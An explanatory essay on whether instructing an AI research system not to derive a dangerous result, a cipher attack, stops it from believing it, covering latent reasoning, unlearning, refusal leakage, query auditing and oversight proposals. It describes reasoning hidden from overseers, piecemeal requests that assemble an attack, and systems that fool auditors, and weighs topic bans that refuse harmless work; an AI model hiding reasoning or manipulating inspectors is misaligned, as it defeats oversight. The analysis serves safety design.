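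Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models in this way on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 got 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 98.5 per cent of the products right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.7 and 65.7 per cent, and GPT-5.2 got 23.2 and 33.2 per cent. The comparison between models is rough, because some providers don't let testers fix how an answer begins. The products have seven or eight digits, so guessing or estimating would almost never give exactly the right answer. The networks must be doing something equivalent to the multiplication, so their correct answers come from unwritten derivations and are not beliefs held without one.

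One way to measure how long a derivation a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning is to find the problems it solves this way half the time and see how long they take a person. For GPT-5.5, the figure is about 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. It also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics alone. The increase was much faster than expected, since an earlier study that used the same set of tasks had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

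Astra's figure of 19 minutes depends heavily on the analysts' assumption that it would fail ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours. Astra got at least 98 per cent right on 10 of the 37 real sets, so there were too few hard problems to show where it fails. Before the analysts added the imaginary sets, the short-answer tasks alone gave an estimate of two and a half hours with no useful upper limit. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new problems lasting two to four hours, and argued that the data support only a figure above 8 minutes.

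These figures are for problems that the model gets wrong half the time, which is far from near-certainty. In the same analysis, Astra's limit at 80 per cent reliability is about a minute and a half. Its abilities are also uneven. Without written steps, Astra solved 77 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems (GPT-5.5 solved 39 per cent), but only 31 per cent of Sudoku puzzles and 15 per cent of KenKen number puzzles.

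An informal experiment from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, gives a better view of the hidden steps. Its author wrote 24 new prompts, most of which require the model to link several facts, and put each of them at least 20 times to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city. The author then made the capital harder to identify:

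| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down a named river | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the river identified by a city on it | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with the city identified by a famous person born there | 20% | 0% |

Astra could not have memorised these questions, because they were new. Its accuracy also fell as the chain grew longer, as one would expect if the network were working through the links one by one. But the bottom row is weak evidence, because 4 right answers out of 20 is not clearly better than guessing. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess at the element has about one chance in seven of being right.

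A different kind of evidence comes from filler, text such as the numbers from 1 to 300 that a model processes before it answers. It contains no information about the question but gives the network more room for calculation. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that several recent models answer better with filler, without being trained to use it. With 300 counting tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved from 18 to 34 per cent accuracy on questions with three links. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent.

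Better answers after filler don't prove that the model derived anything while processing it. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues on the open model Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the model could not connect it to the question. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer off the model's internal activity while it processed the filler. The classifiers did better with a helpful kind of filler than with an unhelpful kind or none, but the presence of the answer in the model's activity doesn't show that the model used it.

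Intermediate results would be stronger evidence than the final answer. In the question about the airport, a tester could look for the capital city in the network's activity and alter it to see whether the model names a different element. If it does, the network is going through the steps. If the tester finds no intermediate result, the model may have reached the answer by association, or it may have stored the steps in a form the tester doesn't recognise.

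A model told not to write out a derivation can therefore still do a short one silently, and an overseer who finds no written trace can't conclude that none took place. Astra probably can't yet derive the attack on the cipher this way, because working out an attack on a widely used cipher would take an expert far longer than an hour, which is more than Astra appears able to do silently in one go. But a long task gives a model many opportunities for silent work, and it may write down harmless-looking notes between them.

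### Correct answers from broken proofs

When a model does write out its reasoning, a tester can check the steps separately from the answer. Inequalities suit this purpose. Suppose the question asks for the largest constant C for which

a + b ≥ C√(ab)

holds for all positive numbers a and b. A model might try a = b = 1, find that C can be at most 2, try a few other pairs, find that they all allow a larger C, and answer 2. The answer is right. But the model hasn't shown that no other pair rules out C = 2, for which it would need an argument such as (√a − √b)² ≥ 0.

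In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on 200 olympiad-level problems. Medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote the problems for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. In about half, the task is to find a constant, and in the other half it is to find the correct relation between two expressions, such as "greater than". Random guessing gets 8.5 per cent of the answers right, and always choosing the most frequent answer gets 18 per cent.

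| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer with sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

On 96 problems where guessing is almost useless, xAI's Grok 3 mini found the right constant in 70 but gave a sound argument in only 4. The most common fault was gaps in the logic, followed by generalising from a few examples.

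Other AI models marked the solutions, and each solution had to satisfy five of them. Sheng and colleagues found that four of these markers agreed with human graders at least 91 per cent of the time. The arithmetic marker agreed only 71 per cent of the time, but it rejected few solutions, so its mistakes can't explain most of the difference. A model might still have carried out internally a step that is missing from its written solution. The study shows that these models reached correct conclusions that they couldn't or didn't justify, but it didn't record how confident they were.

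All four models in the table are old, and newer ones write much better proofs. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level problems, GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49 per cent. On the 45 questions that also have a final answer to check, it scored 75 per cent for the answers. The correlation between marks for answers and marks for proofs was only 0.51, so a good answer is still a fairly poor guide to the argument behind it. The same pattern appears in real research, in the eleven OpenAI preprints whose main conclusions survived mistakes in their proofs.

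Models can also judge an argument better than they can explain the judgement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that they do very well when they only have to guess whether a proof is correct, and much worse when they have to justify the verdict in detail. A model that gives a correct verdict it can't justify still has a belief about whether the derivation works.

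A broken proof makes a theorem less useful, because the proof is what a mathematician wants, but it makes almost no difference to an attack on a cipher. An attack that recovers a known key is just as dangerous if nobody can prove that it must. Similarly, an engineer could use the right constant from one of the inequality problems without caring how the model found it. A laboratory that lets its system propose attacks but forbids it to prove that they work is therefore forbidding a step that an attacker doesn't need.

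Models can also fail to complete a derivation even when they can do most of its individual steps. *ProofGap* (2026) takes written solutions to exercises, removes a single step, and asks models to fill the gap with a formal proof that a computer can check. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 87.9 per cent of 280 gaps in at least one of eight attempts. When they had to prove the entire exercise, Sol succeeded in 21.4 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 13.9 per cent. For exercises on indefinite and definite integrals, the models filled between 72.5 and 92.5 per cent of the gaps, but neither Sol nor Opus 4.8 completed more than 2.5 per cent of the exercises.

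Accumulated errors could produce a difference of this size. If an exercise had 12 steps and a model completed each independently with probability 0.879, its chance of completing the exercise would be 0.879^12, or about 0.21. *ProofGap* points instead to the work of choosing useful intermediate results, checking side conditions and combining the pieces. For the cipher, this means a person who already has the outline of an attack could get a lot of help from a system that couldn't produce the attack alone. Each request would look like a small, harmless problem.

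### Forecasting experiments nobody has run

Mathematical tests always leave some suspicion that the model derived the answer internally. Asking for the result of an experiment largely avoids this problem, because the result doesn't follow from the experiment's description. Someone who predicts it correctly must be relying on patterns in earlier results.

An early example was BrainBench, which tests whether language models can predict results in neuroscience. A model sees two versions of a published abstract, one with the real results and one with altered ones, and has to choose the real one, so guessing is right half the time. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found that language models did better than neuroscientists. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language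 Models*, consider the test too easy, since even a small fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7B, gets more than 80 per cent right. A model may only need to notice which results fit the rest of the abstract, whereas somebody planning an experiment doesn't have an abstract containing the result.

BrainBench is one of the few tests of this kind that measured confidence. The models, like the human experts, were more often right when they were more confident. This is useful but weaker than calibration. Suppose a model's predictions come true 85 per cent of the time when it gives them a credence of 0.99, and 65 per cent of the time when it gives them 0.90. Its more confident predictions are right more often, but anyone who treated 0.99 as near-certainty would be wrong about one time in seven.

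Wen and colleagues designed a harder test using AI research. The model reads descriptions of two methods for the same purpose and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Models often favour the first option, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed.

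GPT-4.1 at first got about 52 per cent right, no better than chance, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older comparisons and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, which raised its accuracy to 77 per cent. The test had 1,585 pairs, so the improvement is too large to be luck.

Training the model to write out its reasoning before it answered didn't help. Two versions trained that way got about 48 per cent of their predictions right, while the version trained only on which method had won got 77 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning was poor because GPT-4.1's predictions were no better than chance before training.

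The comparison with human experts is less secure. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs about language processing, and their majority verdict was right for 22 (48.9 per cent). The AI system was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 27, two fewer than the system's.

A further test used unpublished ideas, so the results could not have been in the training data. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system predicted 21 of 33 outcomes correctly, or 63.6 per cent. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

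Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. Across 289 of these, the system averaged 81.3 per cent accuracy on pairs where the shortcut would give the right answer and 68.5 per cent on pairs where it would give the wrong one. The system probably used some of the shortcuts, but it still scored well above chance when they were misleading.

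These predictions are correct guesses, and the study collected no credences to check for calibration. An accuracy of 77 per cent would justify a credence of about 0.77 in a typical prediction, which is short of near-certainty but can still be useful. Suppose a group knows that exactly one of two approaches to the cipher works and that each takes a year to try. If it chooses at random which to try first, it needs 18 months on average. With a predictor that is right 77 per cent of the time, it needs about 15. The saving would be greater with more approaches to rank. It comes from the belief that a particular line of inquiry would succeed, which may be the belief the laboratory most wants to keep out.

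Predicting which research idea will win doesn't require an especially large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past comparisons did this at least as well as the leading general models. The comparisons came only from language processing, and the study didn't measure how much the predictions would help a working researcher.

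GPT-4.1's improvement from 52 to 77 per cent is also a reason not to rely on simply asking when testing a model for a belief. A tester who had stopped after the first result would have concluded that the model had no information about which methods work. Some of the improvement must have come from new information in the 6,000 examples, but the same examples raised an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 45 to 54 per cent. This suggests that GPT-4.1 already had much of the information it needed and had not been using it.

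### Conclusions scattered across the training data

A model's forecasts depend on patterns in facts it has read. A more direct test removes a particular fact from the training data, leaves indirect evidence for it, and checks whether the model states the fact anyway. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran five tasks of this kind in *Connecting the Dots*. In one, each training document gave the distance between an unnamed city and one of several known cities. The researchers then asked the model which city the unnamed one was.

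GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could often state the missing fact and use it for other tasks without writing any chain of thought. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In some cases the models succeeded after training on the scattered documents but failed when given all the same examples in a single prompt. They learned the missing fact even though they were trained only to predict the documents.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to explain new observations. It also describes evidence that models absorb information more readily from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. A model trained on a mixture of good and bad cryptography papers might therefore learn which sources to trust, even though no document in the mixture identified the reliable ones.

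Other experiments show how limited this kind of inference can be. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to GPT-4o and three smaller models, then asked questions that required combining two facts. For example, one document might name a person's spouse and another might give the spouse's birthplace, and the models might be asked where the person's spouse was born. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts. They could succeed if one fact was invented and the other was real, perhaps because a real fact appears many times and in many forms in the original training data.

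Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The models learned to follow the chains without writing out intermediate steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly with it. Astra's results show that a much larger model can follow longer chains of well-known facts, but not that it can do the same with facts that appeared once or twice in its training data.

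For the cipher, the effect of refusing therefore depends on how the evidence is spread across papers. If hundreds of papers each contain a small sign of the same weakness, a model might state the weakness after ordinary training, just as the models in *Connecting the Dots* identified a city from its distances to other cities. If the conclusion depends on combining two obscure results, a model that never writes out the combination is much more likely to miss it. An instruction not to derive the conclusion would help in the second case but not in the first, because the model would already have formed the belief during training.

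Identifying the city is more than believing that an answer exists, since the model can name the city and use it. For a simple fact, holding the conclusion is the same as having the construction. The two can differ for an attack with thousands of details, but these experiments don't test anything that large.

### Knowledge that developers take out

Developers can try to keep a model from knowing about a subject instead of instructing it to leave the subject alone. They can filter the relevant documents out of the training data, or train the finished model to lose what it has learned about the subject, which researchers call unlearning.

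*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained from the beginning on data filtered to remove documents about a dangerous subject in biology. The models lacked that knowledge, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Their ignorance held up much better under later tampering than safeguards that developers had added after training. But the models could still use the missing information if a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

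One would expect this if filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to reason. A research system that had never seen a paper on breaking ciphers would have less evidence, and its credence that an attack exists would probably stay closer to what its general knowledge suggests. If a user then gave it the papers, it could read them and revise that credence within minutes. The protection lasts only as long as the system has no other way to get the information, and a research system that can't read recent papers isn't very useful.

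Filtering out every document that states a conclusion may still leave hundreds that hint at it, and *Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can sometimes recover a conclusion from hints. Testing the model only on the deleted facts would not detect this, so the tester should also ask about the conclusion itself and about things that would follow from it. Unlearning raises a similar concern, because a network may store a conclusion separately from the facts that support it. Removing the facts could then leave the conclusion in place.

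A low score is also easy to misread. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, random guessing should give about 25 correct answers, and anything from 17 to 33 would be unremarkable. To show that the filter caused a score in that range, the tester should give the same questions to a model that had the same training without the filter. If that model also scores 25, the questions were too hard and the results can't be used to judge the filter's effect.

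A model's refusal to answer shows how it behaves but not what it believes, so testers should not count refusals as wrong answers. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a score of 10 would reveal more than a score of 25, which is the average score from guessing. Guessing almost never produces a score as low as 10, so a model that scores 10 has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

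## Choosing what a refusal should cover

A model that avoids the right answers on a test reveals that it knows them. A research system can likewise reveal a conclusion by declining a task, depending on what makes it decline. The laboratory's instruction not to work out an attack on the cipher could be read as at least six rules. Each has to be judged against the three things the laboratory might not want the system to arrive at: the belief that an attack exists, the belief that a particular approach would produce one, and the attack itself.

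### What each rule acts on

The narrowest rule forbids the system from writing out a derivation. The system can still hold both beliefs under this rule, because it can form them from patterns in published work. The rule also does little to stop short attacks, because the system may be able to work those out silently. It mainly prevents derivations that are too long for silent reasoning, but it leaves the laboratory unable to read what the system does work out.

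If the rule covers the whole topic, the system refuses every request to analyse the cipher, whatever the analysis would find. The system may still believe that an attack exists, because it reads about similar ciphers, but it adds no evidence of its own and doesn't help anyone assemble an attack. The rule is hard to apply at the edge of the topic. A cipher can be written as a set of equations, so a user can request the same work by submitting the equations without the cipher's name. A user who already has an outline of an attack can also ask for one missing step at a time.

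Removing premises works earlier, by limiting what the system learns. Without papers on ciphers of this design, its credence that an attack exists should fall back towards the rate at which ciphers in general are broken, and it has less reason to prefer one approach to another. The filtering experiments suggest that this effect lasts only until someone gives the system the papers. The general rate alone may also give a bank enough reason to replace its cipher.

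The laboratory could instead let the system form any belief and restrict which credences users may ask for. To hide the attack, such a rule has to cover indirect questions, because a user could reconstruct a 10,000-bit attack from about 10,000 correct yes-or-no answers. The rule has to cover indirect questions even if it is only meant to hide the system's belief that an attack exists. If the system won't say whether there is an attack but gives a credence of 0.9 that there is one beginning with a 1, the user knows that its credence that some attack exists is at least 0.9.

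Finally, the laboratory could let the system think and talk freely but stop it from running computer searches for attacks, testing candidates, or using them on real systems. This doesn't affect the system's beliefs, but it makes the attack harder to obtain, because the system can't correct its guesses without testing them. But a user with an ordinary computer could run the tests instead, so this rule mostly protects against the system acting alone.

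### What a refusal by result gives away

The remaining rule, which may seem the most sensible, is to help with every derivation except those whose result would be dangerous. A system following it can analyse a hundred sound ciphers and decline to analyse only the broken one.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.30 that a derivation would lead to an attack. The system refuses in 95 per cent of dangerous cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, an observer who sees a refusal should move to

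(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89.

If the system helps, the observer should lower their probability to about 0.02. If a rule bars the whole topic, the system refuses in both cases and the observer's probability stays at 0.30.

Under the assumptions of the earlier search example, searching is worthwhile only at a credence above 0.5, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.89 can lead an observer to start searching. The refusal therefore withholds the attack from one user but gives everyone who hears about the refusal a reason to search for it.

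The refusal also reveals which approach to try. Suppose exactly one of seven approaches works and an observer considers them equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.14. The observer asks the system to develop all seven, and it refuses one and helps with the other six. With the same error rates as before, this pattern is 361 times as likely if the refused approach works as it is if any particular other one does. The observer should now be 98 per cent sure that the refused approach works, without having received any of its derivation.

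This rule can't keep the belief out of the system either. The system must estimate the result before it can refuse in 95 per cent of dangerous cases and only 5 per cent of harmless ones. If its credences are well calibrated and 30 per cent of all cases are dangerous, its credence that a case is dangerous averages 0.89 over the cases it refuses. Better estimates make a refusal reveal more. With refusal rates of 99 and 1 per cent, an observer who sees a refusal reaches a credence of 0.98 that the case is dangerous.

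The laboratory could make refusals less informative by refusing more harmless requests at random. A refusal multiplies the observer's odds by the refusal rate for dangerous cases divided by the rate for harmless ones, which is 19 in the first example. To keep the observer's probability at or below 0.5, the system would have to refuse about 41 per cent of harmless requests instead of 5. It would also have to make the same choice each time a user repeats a request. Otherwise, a user could ask twenty times, count the refusals, and work out which rate applied.

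### Denials in databases

Database researchers faced this problem long before anyone wrote rules for AI systems. A statistical database answers questions about totals and maxima while keeping individual entries private, and a program called an auditor decides which questions to answer. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which checks for breaches after the answers have been given, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new question as it arrives. If an online auditor looks at the true answers to make that decision, its refusals can reveal them. An offline auditor can look at them safely because it doesn't refuse any questions.

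Suppose a database holds the bonuses of three employees, in thousands of dollars. A user asks for the total and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest bonus. An auditor looks up the true answer and refuses to give it only if it would reveal somebody's bonus. The largest can't be below 5, because three numbers below 5 add up to less than 15. If it is 9, the user can't tell whose it is, so the auditor answers. If it is exactly 5, all three bonuses must be 5, so the auditor refuses, and a user who understands the rule learns every bonus from the refusal.

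Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. Their auditor decides whether to answer a new question based on that question and the earlier questions and answers, without using the true answer to the new question. The user already has all the information the auditor uses and could predict its decision, so a denial provides no information. In the example, an answer of 5 is possible and would expose everyone, so this auditor always denies the question, even when the largest bonus is 9 and answering would do no harm.

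For some questions, an ordinary auditor already behaves this way. Once the user knows the total of three employees' bonuses, the total for the first two reveals the third by subtraction, whatever the bonuses are, so denying that question reveals nothing about them. The difficulty arises with questions such as the largest value, where the danger depends on the answer. The journal version of the paper, *Denials leak information* (2013), is named after this problem. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposed a further mechanism that covers sums, maxima and minima together.

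By the standard of Kenthapadi and colleagues, a refusal is safe only if somebody without the secret could have predicted it. A topic rule doesn't always meet this standard. If the laboratory's system declines to analyse any widely used cipher, users learn nothing about a particular cipher when the system refuses to analyse it. But if the system spends February studying one cipher and the laboratory adds only that cipher to its forbidden list in March, anybody who compares the old and new lists can infer something about what the system found. The standard also applies to everything else a user can observe. If the system refuses one request in a second and another after an hour, the delay suggests that it did some of the work first.

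### The harmless work a topic rule forbids

Refusing by topic is predictable, but it turns down more harmless requests. Suppose users make 1,000 requests about the cipher, 300 of which would lead to something dangerous. With the error rates above, refusing by result turns down 285 dangerous requests and 35 harmless ones, and lets 15 dangerous ones through. A topic rule turns down all 1,000, including the 700 harmless ones.

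A topic rule refuses more harmless requests as dangerous ones become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests are dangerous, it refuses 990 harmless ones to stop them. Refusing by result blocks only about 50 harmless requests, but each refusal still leaks information. It raises an observer's probability that the request is dangerous from 0.01 to 0.16, which is enough for the bank to replace its cipher.

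Some of the harmless requests come from the people the laboratory most wants to help. A bank may need to know whether a product implements the cipher correctly, how long its data will stay secure, or which replacement is best. If the system refuses every request about the cipher, the bank is worse off, while an attacker with access to another system may lose nothing.

A rule can be predictable without covering the whole topic, because it can depend on anything visible in the request. For example, the system might refuse every request for a procedure that recovers keys but answer questions about faulty implementations and replacements. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 requests ask for such a procedure, including 290 of the 300 dangerous ones. The system then refuses 110 harmless requests, compared with 700 under a total ban, and lets 10 dangerous ones through. Its refusals reveal nothing about what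 the refused work would have found. These numbers are invented, and a determined user would disguise the request, but the rule refuses far fewer harmless requests than a total ban.

The table compares the six rules.

| Rule | Belief that an attack exists | Belief that a particular approach works | The attack itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written derivation | Survives | Survives | Harder to produce if it is long |
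| No work on the topic | May survive in the system; refusal reveals nothing | May survive in the system; refusal reveals nothing | Withheld, unless users disguise requests |
| No derivation with a dangerous result | System must hold it; refusal reveals it | System must hold it; refusal reveals it | Withheld in most cases |
| Premises removed | Weaker until somebody supplies the papers | Much weaker until somebody supplies the papers | Harder to produce until then |
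| Some credences off limits | Survives in the system; users don't hear it | Survives in the system; users don't hear it | Harder to read off, if the rule covers indirect questions |
| No searching, testing or acting | Survives | Survives | Harder to produce, unless users run the tests |

None of the six reliably keeps the system from believing that an attack exists. Removing premises comes closest, but it also removes most of the system's value for cryptography.

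### A predictor that can withhold its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that would report beliefs without having goals of its own. Its core, the Predictor, receives a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training pushes that probability towards the one an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same data, and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. The paper offers requirements, arguments and some proofs, but nobody has yet built a system that meets all the requirements.

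When the data settle whether a statement is true, the ideal probability is 0 or 1. The Predictor's target is therefore logically omniscient, in the sense that troubled Good and Garber. A real Predictor has limited computing power and falls short of this target, so if it gives such a statement a probability of 0.7, the number reflects computational uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that uncertainty to future work. They claim that serious overconfidence becomes rare across the questions people ask, but, like the theorems on logical induction, this doesn't guarantee how confident the Predictor will be about a particular cipher on a particular day.

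The Predictor can estimate an answer directly, or it can first judge intermediate statements suggested by a second component, the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to a proof sketch, which may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct estimate does. Switching off the Explainer is the closest equivalent to refusing to derive a conclusion. The Predictor would still return its direct estimate, so the refusal wouldn't prevent belief, though it might make the belief less certain.

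The training also makes it hard to exclude the question. Most of the training data consists of records of people's claims, and the Explainer has to include the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why someone made it. If even a single document contains the claim that the cipher is broken, the Predictor must therefore learn to estimate whether it is.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor might implicitly "know" deductions that never appear in its answers, for example in its hidden layers. Their condition of epistemic caution doesn't exclude this, because it only limits unwarranted confidence. At one setting, the Predictor fails the condition if it assigns a statement a probability above 0.95 when the ideal reasoner would assign less than 0.90, or below 0.05 when the ideal reasoner would assign more than 0.10. An answer of 0.5 meets the condition even if the Predictor's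 hidden layers contain the whole attack.

They reply that the design exposes hidden beliefs to the extent that they can be put into words. The Explainer has to state its reasoning explicitly, the Predictor has to give each statement a probability, and people can question the Predictor about any of them. They concede that some beliefs might be impossible to put into words. But they argue that their safety result doesn't depend on finding every hidden belief, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which they expect to be very rare. This argument addresses the worry that the Predictor might pursue a hidden aim. It is less useful to the laboratory, because it doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor.

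A separate check, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it, then converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.001 if the system withholds the answer and 0.01 if it releases it. The difference is about 2.3, so with α = 0.5 the guardrail withholds the answer.

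This calculation includes the answer itself, so whether the guardrail refuses depends on what the answer is. A user who sees a refusal can therefore use it as evidence about the answer, as the observer who moved from 0.30 to 0.89 did.

The leak can even defeat the guardrail. Suppose users can infer so much from a refusal that the harm has a probability of 0.009 when the system withholds the answer. The difference is then only about 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the guardrail releases the answer. This result is reasonable, since withholding would have achieved little, but the laboratory has lost its protection. Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that situations in which it carries risk need separate analysis. A refusal that reveals the answer is one of those situations. As a remedy, the system could follow Kenthapadi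 and colleagues by deciding before it looks at its own answer, and withholding whenever any answer an outsider considers possible would be too harmful. The proposal allows this, because the code around the Predictor may apply any explicit and audited rule.

Small releases can also add up. If 10,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.001, each one stays under a threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the log-odds by 10, which takes the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.96. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable releases can combine like this, and suggest setting a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers. Anyone who wants to limit which credences users may ask for needs such a budget, because a user can get around a list of forbidden questions by assembling an attack from the answers to permitted ones.

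### Building AI that knows little about people

Another proposal is to keep an AI ignorant instead of silent. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on advanced AI that does not model humans, meaning that it has not learned what people want, approve of or overlook. This would in effect remove a very large number of premises from the AI's reasoning.

Their main reason is that people could then audit the system's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good if the AI knows nothing about them. But if it has learned what they approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good, especially if such designs are easier to find than good ones.

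Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and inspectors approve 95 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.68. If knowledge of the inspectors gets 60 per cent of bad designs approved, the probability falls to 0.15, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A system with a good psychological model of people is close to one that can manipulate them, so a small mistake in building it could do more harm than the same mistake in a system without such a model. If a programming error reversed the system's objective, they would prefer that objective to concern abstract puzzles rather than human preferences.

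Telling a system to avoid explicit reasoning about people would do very little to make an audit independent. A language model trained on human writing has already learned a lot about its readers, and that knowledge can shape a transit design even if the model never writes a sentence about the inspectors. For the audit to be independent, the design must not depend on this knowledge at all. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore look for changes at an earlier stage. They suggest, for example, that an AI trained in a virtual environment is much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video.

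Kumar and Garrabrant admit that information about people can get in by other routes. It is hard to describe the task of designing a transit system without describing the people it is for. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Selection is another route. If people reject designs that look wrong and adjust the system until its designs look right, the process favours designs that fool them, even when no version of the system has modelled anybody. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors. They also concede that it is unclear how to get useful work from a system that doesn't model people, and say that their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

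They advise designers to decide early whether modelling humans is a good idea, and to do it very well if it is and not at all if it isn't. The same reasoning counts against removing only some of the premises in the cipher example. A system that has read half the papers on the cipher may have enough evidence to become confident of an attack, but too little to advise the bank well.

A wide ban may also be easier to enforce. An overseer who examines a system's internal activity could probably tell whether it is thinking about physics or people more easily than whether its thinking about people is honest or manipulative. Similarly, it is easier to check that a system hasn't worked on a cipher at all than that it stopped when the work became dangerous.

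### How much restraint is worth

Telling a system not to derive a conclusion seems a weak way to keep it from believing that conclusion. The system can pick up the conclusion from scattered hints during training, work it out silently, or read that somebody else has proved it. A rule for one system also doesn't bind anybody else, as Google found when it withheld its quantum circuits. The instruction can even do harm if the laboratory assumes that an obedient system doesn't know the conclusion and stops testing what it believes.

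The main reason for restraint is to withhold the attack itself, because someone who is certain that an attack exists still has to find it. In the earlier search example, a rule against revealing which of the five approaches works preserves about 40 months of delay, which the bank can use to replace its cipher.

Restraint also leaves the conclusion less certain. If a system with a credence of 0.7 completed the derivation, its credence would move close to 0 or 1, although a good reasoner can't predict which. If it stops, its credence stays at about 0.7. This is too low to justify a public announcement, which required 0.99 in the earlier example, but it is high enough to justify searching and far above what the bank needs. The remaining doubt therefore prevents only decisions in which a mistake would be very serious.

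The value of withholding a design depends on the cost of searching for it. If better AI systems halved the cost of a month's search, searching would be worthwhile at any credence above 0.25 instead of 0.5. The observer at 0.30 would then start searching even without being encouraged by a refusal. The open competition on quantum circuits suggests that searching is already becoming cheaper where a program can test the results. New medicines are much harder to test, so withholding their designs should remain valuable for longer.

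It isn't clear that the laboratory should want to suppress the belief that an attack exists. The bank benefits from learning that the system's credence is 0.3, while a searcher facing the original search costs would not act on it. Both would act on a credence of 0.89. The laboratory might therefore let the system state its credence only when it is below 0.5, but refusal would again depend on the result, so every refusal would reveal a credence of at least 0.5.

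A better policy would fix in advance who receives the system's credence and when. For example, the laboratory could forbid all work on recovering keys and all testing of candidate attacks, and send the affected firms the credence every three months, whether it was 0.02 or 0.9. The firms could still leak a high number, but outsiders couldn't infer one just by noticing that the laboratory had contacted the firms, as they could if it did so only when the number was high.
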